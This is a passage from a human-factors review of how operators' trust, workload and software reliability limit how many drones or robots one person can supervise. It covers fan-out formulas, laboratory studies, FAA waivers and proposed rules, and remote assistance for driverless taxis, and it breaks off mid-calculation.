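The published paper focuses most on people who often play computer or video games. Clare classed the 18 participants who played at least once a week as gamers. Six of them had read favourable comments, five had read unfavourable ones and seven had read none.

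| | Gamers given unfavourable comments | Gamers given favourable comments |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 6 |
| Area covered | 66.0% | 59.6% |
| Trust during missions | Lower | 35% higher |
| Search tasks and replans | More frequent | Less frequent |
| Time busy | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Gamers primed towards lower trust covered about 10 per cent more ground than those primed towards higher trust. They intervened more often without being significantly busier, much like the best operators in Clare's first data set. Among people who did not game regularly, the priming changed trust ratings but not behavior or performance.

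The 10 per cent figure is much less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The difference was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (*p* = 0.086), and the test appears to have treated each person's two missions as if different people had flown them. Comparing five people with six would give even weaker evidence. Clare also chose to analyse gamers separately only after noticing that they used the interface differently, and differences found in subgroups this way often do not reappear in later experiments.

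Describing the gamers as "primed to lower trust" may be misleading, because those who read unfavourable comments did not rate their trust significantly lower than those who read nothing. The favourable comments affected trust more clearly, so they may have made some gamers complacent.

Still, the gamers' results illustrate why operators should not trust the software as much as possible. The scheduler was known to search imperfectly, and an operator who trusted it completely would have covered about 56 per cent of the map, like the obedient operator. Operators in the priming experiment averaged 63 per cent, and the best operator reached 85. But 16 of the 96 missions had worse results than the obedient operator's, so intervening more does not always help. Trust needs to match what the software can do, and the right level would be higher with a better scheduler.

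The timing of low trust also seems to matter. In the 17 missions that covered the most ground, operators' trust started fairly low and stayed there. In the 15 that covered the least, it started higher and fell to a similar level only after much of the mission was over.

The CHAS model also suggests that the lightest workload requires more trust than the best search does. In Clare's simulations, the vehicles covered the most ground when initial trust was between 25 and 50 per cent. Below that range, operators intervened so often that they became overloaded, and above it they corrected the software too rarely. But to keep half of the simulated operators below 70 per cent busy throughout a mission, initial trust had to be somewhere between 80 and 100 per cent. A designer who aimed only for a light workload would therefore encourage too much trust. Clare warned that these percentages have no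 practical meaning outside the model, so they can't be used as targets for real operators.

### Trust and the wish to keep control

Low trust may also affect how much work operators want to keep for themselves. In 2024, Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied this for "m:N" operations, in which a few people share many aircraft. For *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, they asked ten people with drone experience to watch videos of simulated package deliveries, one set with six drones and one with 12. The participants did not control the drones.

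The videos divided the job into five parts: preparing for departure, planning the route, flying to the destination, delivering the package and returning. For each part, participants rated how much of it should be automated, from 0 (manual only) to 100 (automation only). They also rated their workload, their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the job themselves.

People with more trust were more willing to let automation handle the outbound flight, the delivery and the return. Trust did not predict their preferences for the two planning tasks, perhaps because mistakes made before take-off are easier to correct. Workload and self-confidence did not predict preferences for any of the five tasks.

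These results fit the idea that distrustful operators take on more manual work, but they do not show that the work then overloads them. A preference expressed after a video may also differ from what someone does with 12 drones in the air. The analysis for each part of the job used 20 sets of ratings from only ten people, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that their tests had an 11 to 67 per cent chance of detecting an effect. Their failure to find a link with workload or self-confidence is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

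Doubling the number of drones raised the average workload rating from 8.8 to 10.3, but the increase was not quite significant (*p* = 0.061). Some participants said that six drones were already a lot, and one put the limit at four. Passive viewers may also have found it hard to judge how demanding the real job would be.

### When workload changes trust

Low trust could raise workload, high workload could lower trust, or poor software could cause both. If a scheduler keeps sending drones to the wrong place, operators have more to correct and good reason to trust it less. The corrections would keep them busy even if their trust stayed the same.

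| Study | What the researchers changed | How they measured trust | How they measured workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare, 60 missions | Nothing intended to change trust | Satisfaction with plans | Time busy |
| Clare, harder missions | Time between prompts | Not available | Time busy |
| Gao and colleagues | Nothing intended to change trust | Inferred from takeovers and interviews | NASA-TLX |
| Clare, Cummings and Repenning | Comments about the scheduler | Ratings every two minutes | Time busy and speed of replies |
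| Zhang and colleagues | Number of drones in the videos | Questionnaire | NASA-TLX |

Only the priming experiment changed trust directly. The others can show that trust, behavior and workload are correlated, but not that low trust caused the extra work.

The priming experiment shows that such a link can be misleading. Among the people who were not regular gamers, the 15 who began with high trust were significantly less busy than the four who began with low trust. But the two groups created search tasks and replanned at similar rates, and took about as long over each replan. Distrust had not made the four intervene more, so their extra work must have had another cause, such as being slower at their other duties.

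Being busy may also make people rely on software they distrust. One participant in the priming experiment wrote, "If there was a lot happening it was easier to just trust". Clare questioned whether this was trust or only reliance caused by overload. If it was only reliance, a researcher who judged trust by counting accepted schedules would mistake the busiest operators for the most trusting.

In the CHAS model, overloaded operators see poor results, lose trust and intervene more, which adds to their workload. The model does not include the possibility that operators give up checking instead. If real operators did this, their workload would fall and the cycle would break, but the danger would be unchecked errors.

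In the harder missions in Clare's second data set, operators received a prompt every 30 seconds and were busy more than 70 per cent of the time for almost the whole mission. They created fewer search tasks as the first half went on, but many more in the second half, which did not happen with a prompt every 45 seconds. The extra effort did not significantly increase the area covered. This looks more like the vicious circle than like operators giving up, but without trust ratings Clare could not tell whether operators intervened more because they trusted the scheduler less.

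## How reliability limits the number of vehicles per operator

Software errors reduce fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can handle, in two ways. The operator has to repair the damage, and may also lose trust and start checking decisions that turn out to be correct. A short formula shows how repairs and extra checking affect fan-out.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then attend to the vehicle to restore its performance. Suppose a drone can fly for ten minutes without attention and then needs one minute. The whole cycle lasts 11 minutes, and the operator has ten of them free for other drones. Fan-out (FO) is the length of the cycle divided by the time each drone takes up:

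FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

In this example, one person can handle 10/1 + 1 = 11 drones. Olsen and Goodrich proposed the formula for ground robots, but it applies equally to aircraft. It gives an upper limit, which the operator can reach only if each drone needs help exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one.

### Waiting time

In practice, vehicles often have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

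FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits an average of one minute for attention, fan-out falls from 11 to 6.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays by having 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Nine were military officers or officer trainees. Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

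| Why the aircraft waited | Average wait |
|---|---|
| The operator was working out and entering a solution | 82 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another aircraft | 35 seconds |
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 264 seconds |

The formula counts time spent on a solution as interaction time and the other two delays as waiting time. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the total delay in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on which scheduling aid the participants had.

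The smallest reduction came with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another aid highlighted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them, though these sometimes solved one conflict by creating another. Participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the aircraft, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that they were not effectively controlling even their four aircraft. An aid can therefore take up the attention it was meant to save, even when it does not malfunction.

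These figures are rough, because only three people used each aid. The researchers also assumed that an operator who was idle while an aircraft needed help had not noticed the problem, so they would have counted someone who was thinking about it as unaware of it.

Waiting time also depends on team size. A waiting time measured with four aircraft probably won't apply to eight, because the operator then has to divide attention among more aircraft.

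### How errors change fan-out

An error shortens neglect time because the operator has to return to the vehicle sooner. It also lengthens the average interaction time if correcting the error takes longer than routine attention.

Suppose the drone in the example also makes one decision every six minutes, and a wrong decision takes three minutes to repair. The values in the table hold if errors and routine needs arise at random and the operator notices every error.

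| Reliability | Average neglect time | Average interaction time | Fan-out with no waiting | Fan-out with a one-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 11 | 6 |
| 95% | 9.2 minutes | 1.15 minutes | 9 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 6 | 4 |

With no waiting, a fall in reliability from 100 to 80 per cent reduces the number of drones an operator can manage by five. With a one-minute wait, the reduction is only two, because waiting has already made the team smaller. An experiment with a confusing display could therefore underestimate how much reliability matters with a good one.

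Unnoticed errors can make the formula misleading, because worse software can appear to allow a larger team. If a drone searches the wrong field for 20 minutes and nobody realises, a researcher who measures neglect time as the time until the operator next steps in will count all 20 minutes.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes identical vehicles. For a mixed team, adding up the share of the operator's time that each vehicle needs is better. The drone in the example needs one minute in 11, or 9 per cent. A ground robot that can run alone for three minutes and then needs two minutes of attention takes up 40 per cent. Two drones and two robots would occupy 98 per cent of the operator's time. Averaging the two fan-outs, 11 and 2.5, would wrongly suggest a team of six or seven.

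*Combinatorial Effects of Unmanned Vehicles on Operator's Mental Workload and Performance* reports an experiment in which 16 people searched with one or two drones and one or two ground robots. Larger teams took longer, raised workload and made no better use of the vehicles. Because every team included both types of vehicle, the experiment cannot show whether mixing them made the task harder.

Problems that arrive together can also make a team too large. If four of the example drones take off at the same time, all four may need attention after ten minutes. The operator is busy for only about a third of the mission, but the last drone still waits three minutes. If it drifts out of its search area after two minutes of waiting, the team is too large. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) describes a 2014 model by Breslow and colleagues that accounts for this by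 including how long the operator has to solve a problem before damage occurs.

Finally, the formula treats each vehicle as independent. When several drones watch a fire together and one leaves to refuel, the operator may have to move the others to close the gap. But coordination can also save work if the drones rearrange themselves or the operator can move them all with one command.

### The cost of errors and the cost of distrust

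The basic formula allows the operator to be busy every minute of the mission. But Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. At that limit, an operator can be busy for 42 minutes of each hour.

The following illustration divides those 42 minutes among identical vehicles, using invented numbers. Each vehicle needs two minutes of routine attention and makes ten decisions an hour. Checking a decision takes half a minute, and repairing a wrong one takes three minutes. If *c* is the share of decisions the operator checks and *e* is the share that are wrong, then

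minutes per vehicle = 2 + 10 × (0.5*c* + 3*e*)

| Reliability | Decisions checked | Routine attention | Checking | Repairs | Total per vehicle | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 2 min | 1 min | 0.3 min | 3.3 min | 12 |
| 95% | 20% | 2 min | 1 min | 1.5 min | 4.5 min | 9 |
| 95% | 100% | 2 min | 5 min | 1.5 min | 8.5 min | 4 |
| 80% | 100% | 2 min | 5 min | 6 min | 13 min | 3 |

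When reliability falls from 99 to 95 per cent and checking stays the same, the extra repairs reduce the team by three vehicles, from 12 to nine. If the operator then loses trust and checks everything, the team shrinks by another five, to four, even though reliability is still 95 per cent.

When software is poor, errors limit the number of vehicles more than checking does. At 80 per cent reliability, an operator who still checked only a fifth of decisions would need nine minutes per vehicle and could handle four. Checking every decision would reduce that only to three.

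The illustration assumes that every error needs a full repair, whether or not the operator checked the decision, but a check may catch a bad route before the drone flies it. If checking prevented every repair, it would save time whenever more than one decision in six was wrong. An operator with software that is 80 per cent reliable could then handle six vehicles by checking everything, compared with five by checking a fifth of decisions. With 95 per cent reliability, checking everything would still waste time, allowing six vehicles instead of ten. How much an operator should check therefore depends on the software's reliability, which is why trust calibration affects team size.

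An operator may sensibly check every decision that could lead to a death, even if the time this takes means supervising fewer drones.

Faster checks would also raise the limit. If a clearer display cut each check from 30 seconds to 15, an operator who checked every decision by the 95 per cent reliable software could handle seven vehicles instead of four, without having to trust the software more.

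### Predicting the best team size

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested whether measurements from one team size could predict the best size. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze in eight minutes. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a named American city on a map, a stand-in for identifying something in a camera image. Participants gained a point for each object brought out of the maze and lost one for each robot still inside at the end.

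The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they fetched more from deep in the maze. They also lost more robots than the smaller teams. The best team size was between four and six robots, depending on how much a lost robot mattered compared with a collected object.

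The researchers then used the data from each team size to make a separate prediction, with four different methods.

| Method | Predicted fan-out |
|---|---|
| Average number of robots active | Rose with the number of robots supplied; about 4 when measured with eight |
| NT/IT + 1 | Rose with the number supplied; between 4 and 6 only when measured with six or eight |
| NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | Fairly consistent, but too low |
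| Time and performance combined | 3 when measured with two, four or eight robots; 5 when measured with six |

The basic formula failed because neglect time changed greatly with team size. With few robots, participants had time to spare and often stepped in to adjust a route. With more robots, they left each one alone until it reached its goal, which also tended to be further away. Interaction time was only about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two.

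Neglect time depends partly on the operator. Someone who distrusts a robot may return to it before it needs help, which shortens the measured neglect time and lowers the predicted fan-out. Researchers cannot tell from the measurement alone whether the robot needed attention or the operator only thought it did.

Including waiting time made the predictions more consistent, perhaps because larger teams had both longer neglect times and longer waits. But predictions that are consistently too low could still lead an organisation to employ more operators than it needs. Crandall and Cummings found that none of the four methods reliably predicted the best team size.

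### Reliable and unreliable aids

The formulas predict that reliable automation makes larger teams possible. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) tested this with 24 pilots in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*. The pilots flew one simulated drone and then two, or two and then one. They had to fly to ten points and report what they saw, look for other targets on the way, and watch for faults in the aircraft. They worked without help, with some information presented as sound, or with an autopilot that kept the drone on its path.

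Pilots did worse on all three tasks with two drones than with one. The sounds and the autopilot both improved performance and reduced the drop caused by adding the second drone. Sound alerts for aircraft faults were particularly useful because pilots could hear them while looking at something else.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* summarizes experiments by Dixon, Wickens and Chang that compared perfect and imperfect automation. It reports that reliable automation reduced workload and could allow one person to control two drones fully, while unreliable automation made it harder to handle several drones. Performance fell as workload rose even when the automation was perfect, so better reliability can raise the limit on team size but not remove it.

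#### Is a poor aid worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon's *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) estimates how reliable an aid has to be to be useful. It combines 35 results from 20 studies of aids that detect or diagnose problems. Aids helped less as their reliability fell, and below about 70 per cent, people did worse with an aid than without one. Reliability made more difference when workload was high, as it often is for someone supervising several vehicles.

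Such an estimate requires experiments that include people with no aid. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) did this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. One group flew without a monitor for aircraft faults, and another had a monitor that was always right. Two more groups had monitors that were right 60 per cent of the time, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. Including the unaided group let the researchers test whether a 60 per cent monitor was worse than no monitor, as well as whether it was worse than a perfect one.

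The 70 per cent threshold is an approximate figure from a line fitted to experiments on many different tasks, so the threshold for any one task could be well above or below it. An aid that is right 75 per cent of the time offers little to someone who is right 90 per cent of the time alone, unless that person has no time to look. The harm an unreliable aid does also depends on whether its errors are false alarms or misses, and on how long each error takes to correct.

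An earlier experiment gives some support to the idea that a poor aid can be worse than none. Prabhala and Gallimore (2004), in *Investigation of Error Rates When Controlling Multiple Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles*, had 12 people identify friendly and enemy targets from three simulated aircraft. An aid labelled the targets with either 50 or 75 per cent accuracy. The following results are for the 50 per cent aid.

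| Use of the aid | Targets identified correctly |
|---|---|
| No aid | 89.7% |
| Aid always on | 85.6% |
| Participant could switch it on and off | About 96% |

Participants got significantly better results when they could switch the aid off than in the other two arrangements. Prabhala and Gallimore suggested that people trusted the aid too much when it was always on, but their data make this doubtful. Participants were right about 86 per cent of the time when the aid was right and 85 per cent when it was wrong, and people who trusted it too much should have done much worse when it was wrong. The aid may have distracted them or taken up their time.

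The benefit of the switch is also hard to explain. Accuracy was about 96 per cent whether participants had the aid on or off, so they may have improved through practice rather than by choosing when to use the aid. Prabhala and Gallimore do not report the order in which participants tried the three arrangements.

A later experiment shows that an aid with reliability close to the 70 per cent threshold does not always do harm. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, had 64 people direct two, four, six or eight simulated vehicles in a task much like the maze task. One group had no help. A second group had an aid that marked two possible cities on the map and was right 70 to 75 per cent of the time. In a third group, vehicles chose their own destinations unless the participant overruled them within 15 seconds. A fourth group had both kinds of help.

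Both kinds of help tended to increase the number of objects collected, especially in larger teams, but only the two together were significantly better than no help. Averaged over the four groups, results again stopped improving after six vehicles. The imperfect aid did no detectable harm, perhaps because participants could quickly see whether a marked city was the one they wanted. A wrong suggestion about where to fire a weapon could do far more harm, so it would be a mistake to treat 70 per cent as a general safety standard.

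### Team sizes reached in the laboratory

For each of several simulations, the 2007 review listed the largest number of vehicles that one operator had controlled effectively. It also classified the automation of navigation and mission decisions. Software handled basic flight control in every case.

| Task | Navigation | Mission decisions | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no aid | Manual | Manual | 1 |
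| Small drones with an autopilot | Consent | Manual | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Manual | Consent | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues' simulated aircraft | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Combat aircraft attacking targets | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | Consent | Choice of options, or consent | 5 |
| Flying munitions searching a wide area | Automatic | Consent or exception | 8 |
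| Air traffic control | Exception | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles in flight | Automatic | Consent | 12 |

The review concluded that operators could manage four or five vehicles when they had some help with navigation and approved the software's mission decisions. They managed eight to 12 only when the vehicles had more autonomy. The review attributed the increase to management-by-exception in navigation or mission decisions, but the missile operators still had to approve mission decisions. Fully automatic navigation better explains why they could manage so many missiles.

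The type of vehicle also helps to explain it. Missiles and flying munitions make fast, one-way trips, which leaves little time or fuel for an operator to do more than choose a target. The experiment with munitions also assumed that the munitions could detect targets and divide up the work without human help, which real ones could not yet do in 2007.

Cummings and colleagues did not present these numbers as fixed limits. They assigned the automation levels themselves, after the fact, to studies designed for other purposes. Most of the studies used expert observation to assess performance, with no common measure of success. Nearly all involved identical vehicles, and the review did not cover operators working as part of a larger team. The table also does not include the reliability of the software, so it cannot show how many fewer vehicles an operator could control if the software became less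 reliable.

Some of the "largest numbers" are not limits. Ruff and colleagues tested no more than four aircraft, so their experiments could not show whether someone could handle five. Dunlap also settled on four, but after testing teams of four, six and eight combat aircraft. Operators in that study had become used to accepting proposals from software that was usually correct, and with more automation they attacked more non-targets. An operator can keep up with a large team by no longer checking the software, but the team may then do more harm.

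The limit also depends on how success is measured. One study in the review combined the costs of fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. It predicted the best results with two to four combat aircraft and a marked decline beyond about five. An operator might therefore be able to manage five aircraft but get better results with three.

More recent research has not settled on a number. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski reviewed 35 non-military experiments in which one person directed several robots. They found few that looked for the point at which adding robots stops improving results. Two research teams put that point at about nine robots, while in the maze experiment it was six.

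### Monitoring and controlling

Limits vary partly because researchers mean different things by "handling" a vehicle. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) found in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that experienced military drone operators could monitor the condition of about 15 drones but control only three.

In the monitoring tests, five operators watched for faults and did not have to use the cameras. At first they compared 13 readings for each drone with a paper checklist, and they found monitoring five drones exhausting within an hour. Porat and colleagues then improved the display step by step, with at least a month between tests.

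| Display | Result |
|---|---|
| Paper checklist, one drone on screen at a time | Five drones were exhausting; finding the cause of a fault took 13 minutes on average |
| Automatic warnings, all drones on screen | Operators monitored ten drones and detected most faults within about five seconds |
| Readings grouped into four categories | Operators felt they were losing control after the 17th drone was added |
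| One warning icon per drone on the map, with alerts for straying off route | Operators monitored 15 to 17 drones |
| Graphs showing how each reading had changed | Operators found most causes within five minutes, but managed only ten drones |

The last result shows how much fan-out depends on what the operator's job includes. The graphs helped operators find out why a fault had occurred, but this took attention away from the other drones. Operators spent more interaction time on each fault, so fan-out fell. The same five people took part throughout, so practice may explain some of the earlier improvement.

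Controlling a drone takes much longer than glancing at a warning icon, because the operator has to interpret its video, decide what to do and move the camera or the aircraft. In one test, ten operators used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended.

Porat and colleagues later gave operators tools that could move a camera along a drawn path, return it to listed points or link two drones. With these tools, one person using three drones to watch a building missed 3 per cent of departing vehicles, compared with 1 per cent for a team of three people without the tools. With four drones, some operators felt lost and ignored at least one of the video feeds. The tools probably helped, but watching one building was also easier than dealing with three separate places.

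An extra drone can make a job easier if it works on the same task. Operators following a vehicle through a city kept the camera locked on it 42 per cent of the time with two linked drones, compared with 31 per cent with one. They often used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up. The number of separate tasks may therefore limit an operator more than the number of aircraft.

Operators' workload rose sharply as the team grew in a wildfire simulation described in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020). Five aerospace students looked for fires during three ten-minute phases, starting with three drones and receiving more in each later phase. The students found three drones manageable but had more difficulty in the later phases, when they had more than six.

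| Average rating | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 2.9 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Situation awareness | 9.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

Recordings of brain activity also suggested that workload rose from phase to phase. The extra drones were not the only possible cause, because the search area grew along with the team and the phases always came in the same order.

The students had to manage the drones' effects on one another as well as the drones themselves, and doubling a team from three drones to six raises the number of pairs from three to 15. To reduce this work, the software let students direct drones in groups, and most did so in the later phases. The others kept managing each drone separately, which was harder, and said they distrusted the automation because it was not transparent or reliable enough. There were only five students, but their choices show how distrust can keep a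 team small even when the software could support a larger one.

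## Operator-to-vehicle ratios in real operations

In the United States, a person may normally operate only one small drone at a time, however good its software is. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022) comes from Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for small drones. It applies to anyone who works the controls, acts as the pilot in charge or serves as a visual observer, who watches the sky around the drone. The online edition of the code, eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), still included Part 107 after an update in May 2026.

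This 1:1 limit comes from law and applies equally to drones flown by hand and drones that plan their own routes, so better software does not raise it. A company that wants one pilot to run several drones has to apply to the FAA for a waiver.

### Waivers for Wing and Zipline

The delivery company Wing (2022) described its pilots as overseeing many flights at once across whole service areas from remote operations centres, much like air traffic controllers. The software plans each route, checks the aircraft's health, and flags and responds to problems. According to the company, an individual flight needs no human interaction.

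In the summer of 2025, the FAA let one Wing pilot operate up to 50 drones (*Certificate of Waiver*, 2025). Another FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), for the delivery company Zipline, allows up to ten.

| | Wing | Zipline |
|---|---|---|
| Drones per pilot | Up to 50 | Up to 10 |
| Dates | 28 May to 31 August 2025 | 19 November 2025 to 2 July 2027 |
| Flights beyond the pilot's sight | Not covered by this waiver | Allowed |
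| Visual observers | As described in Wing's application | Enough to watch at least two miles around each drone |
| Location | Areas with restricted access | Areas with restricted access |
| Maximum height | 200 feet, or 400 with advance notice to other pilots | 699 feet at one site, 2,600 at another |

Neither waiver describes ordinary deliveries over a town. Zipline's waiver does not allow it to carry other people's property for payment. Under both waivers, the drones follow preplanned routes automatically while the pilot supervises and can fly one by hand if necessary. The pilot receives an alert if the system performs poorly, the control link is lost, a drone leaves its area or an intruder enters it.

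Many of Zipline's conditions concern reliability and communications. A fault in one drone must not affect the others, and each drone needs a separate system that can bring it down safely if the command system fails. These conditions matter more as the team grows, because one person could perhaps rescue a single drone after a lost link but not 50 at once, so the drones have to recover without help. Zipline must also stop flying if a drone loses its GPS signal or if the pilot and any observer can no longer talk to each other.

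The main clause on operating several drones is the same in both waivers except for the number of drones allowed. It sets no maximum error rate, workload score or response time, so it does not explain why one company was allowed 50 drones and the other 10. The reasons may be in the companies' applications. Wing's waiver does not require the company to measure its pilots' trust in the software.

The number of drones per pilot also understates the staffing. If Zipline needed one pilot and four observers for ten drones, the ratio of people to drones would be 1:2. Wing's waiver likewise requires whatever crew the company listed in its application.

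The FAA has also waived the one-aircraft rule for operations closer to ordinary delivery. Another *Certificate of Waiver*, for Zipline's delivery operation in Concord, North Carolina, permits both operating several drones at once and flying over people.

### Rules for flights beyond visual line of sight

The FAA wants to replace many of these individual permissions with a general rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight. It published a proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress required a final rule within 16 months of that date. On 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline, the final version had been under government review since July (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The details below describe the proposal and may change.

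The FAA's proposal would set no single operator-to-vehicle ratio. The agency would judge plans to fly several drones case by case, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Certified operators would have "flight coordinators" who oversee the aircraft and intervene if safety requires it. The coordinators would not need a pilot's certificate. The lawyer Sarah Nilsson adds that a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions (Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*).

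The emergency half of that test could be far stricter than the other half. Suppose each drone needs one minute of attention an hour. A coordinator who is busy no more than 70 per cent of the time could handle 42 drones. If a storm forces all 42 to divert and each diversion takes the coordinator 30 seconds, the last drone waits more than 20 minutes. The company would have to assign fewer drones or use ones that can divert themselves.

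Coordinators would give high-level commands through the software instead of controlling the drones directly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry groups and many operators objected because this effectively rules out traditional control by a pilot. Giving only high-level commands would also change how distrust can affect workload. In the experiments on manual takeovers, people could drive a robot themselves if they doubted the software. A flight coordinator who has doubts about a drone could only give it another command, which takes less time but still depends on the software they distrust.

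Part 108 could eventually produce better evidence on ratios than the waivers do. Operators would have to record the time and length of every flight and the names of the staff assigned to it, which is enough to work out how many drones each coordinator had in the air at any moment. They would also have to report losses of control or communication and unplanned landings to the FAA. Researchers could combine the flight records with these reports to check whether incidents become more common as coordinators take on more drones. However, the FAA's list of records does not include workload or trust, so the data could not explain any increase.

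### The human-factors case for caution

The FAA funded a study of what it would need to know before relaxing the one-aircraft rule. The study, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), came from ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the agency. Its first listed author is the roboticist Julie Adams.

The researchers first reviewed about 100 papers. Most reported experiments with people in simulators, and none reported a field study of real vehicles on the kinds of missions companies plan to fly. Teams ranged from two to 20 vehicles. Many of the simulators did not model realistic flight, and most participants had neither a drone pilot's certificate nor other aviation experience. Experimenters often asked participants to rate their workload, trust or awareness, but seldom measured the outcomes a regulator most needs to know about, such as collisions, lost aircraft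 and airspace violations.

#### Where a supervisor could go wrong

ASSURE then analysed two jobs in detail. In the first, one person in a control room supervises up to 100 identical drones, each making a separate delivery. In the second, one person outdoors in rough country supervises up to 11 drones of different types that work together to start a controlled fire along a ridge. The fire job uses far fewer drones but involves nearly twice as many different tasks for the supervisor, who has to coordinate the aircraft with one another and with people on the ground. This is a good reason for the FAA to judge cases individually, since a number of drones that is safe for delivering parcels could be far too high for managing a fire.

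For each task, the researchers listed ways the supervisor could fail to perceive, interpret, decide or act correctly. They identified 78 possible causes of wrong decisions, 18 of which involved automation. Only four of those 18 were hardware or software failures, and the other 14 were human biases in trusting or understanding the automation.

The researchers did not estimate how often each cause would occur, so that count does not show that misplaced trust is a bigger danger than faulty software. One common software fault could cause more accidents than 14 rare biases. The two problems do need different remedies, though. A company can repair or replace faulty equipment, while ASSURE suggests better training or clearer displays for people who trust the software too much or too little.

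#### A computer model of 100 delivery drones

ASSURE had also planned to test human participants, but in September 2021 the project dropped those tests and expanded its computer modelling. The team used IMPRINT Pro, a US Army program that simulates a person working through a series of tasks and estimates their workload.

The program normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. The researchers thought this unrealistic for someone scanning a display, so they chose a logarithmic curve, on which each extra drone adds less than the one before. Going from 50 drones to 100 then adds as much workload as going from 10 to 20. On the program's usual straight line, the first increase would add five times as much as the second.

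The model covers a work shift in which the supervisor gradually takes on drones, monitors them on flights of up to 20 minutes and stops receiving long flights 20 minutes before a break. The number of drones in the air depends partly on the pace of launches. If ten take off every 30 seconds, 100 are up within five minutes. If only one takes off every 30 seconds, launching 100 takes 50 minutes, and no more than about 40 could be in the air together because each flight lasts at most 20 minutes.

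The team ran 8,875 simulations of normal operations, covering 355 combinations of conditions 25 times each. The nature of the task had a significant effect on workload, but the shift pattern did not. The maximum number of drones and the number launched together often had the largest effects, though most effects were small or close to zero.

This does not show that 100 drones are hardly more work than 50, because the logarithmic curve assumes much of that result, and the researchers had found no adequate data on workload with more than about 10 to 15 drones to check the curve against. These runs also left out launches, deliveries, landings and all unexpected events, although the study simulated some emergencies and distractions separately. Because the supervisor was simulated, the model produced no ratings of trust.

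### One person and 100 robots in the field

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a real test with about 100 vehicles. Its OFFSET programme developed swarms of small drones and ground robots for use in cities and ended with a field exercise in November 2021. Adams, who had worked on the ASSURE study, worked with one of the teams and later published an analysis of its results with Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker.

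One person, the "swarm commander", supervised a mixed swarm of more than 100 robots at a military training site. The commander chose a task, such as watching a building, and the software assigned robots to it and planned their movements. One command could occupy many robots, so this 1:100 ratio is very different from one person supervising 100 separate delivery flights.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from body sensors, using an algorithm that combined several kinds of demand, including mental effort, speech and physical activity. The estimates frequently exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions.

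This is much better evidence than a simulation would give that one person can direct a swarm of that size, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so comfortably or for a whole working day. Workload was nearly the limiting factor, though the commander got through the peaks. The workload estimates cannot show how much the commander trusted the robots, or whether the commander stopped checking them at the busiest times.

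Software can coordinate larger teams than this. *GURU*, the system for large teams of aircraft, has coordinated 200 in simulation, but a person responsible for approving its important actions might reach their limit with far fewer aircraft.

### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxi companies also employ people who each support many vehicles, but these people mostly answer requests for help. For example, a car that cannot determine whether a lane is closed sends a question with pictures to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car goes on driving itself.

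In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of the taxi company Cruise, said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. The company said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. In February 2026 its rival Waymo told a US senator it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

These ratios of staff to fleet are not fan-outs, because most of the cars need nothing at any given moment. If each of 20 cars needs help 3 per cent of the time, the average number needing it at once is

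20 × 0.03 = 0.6

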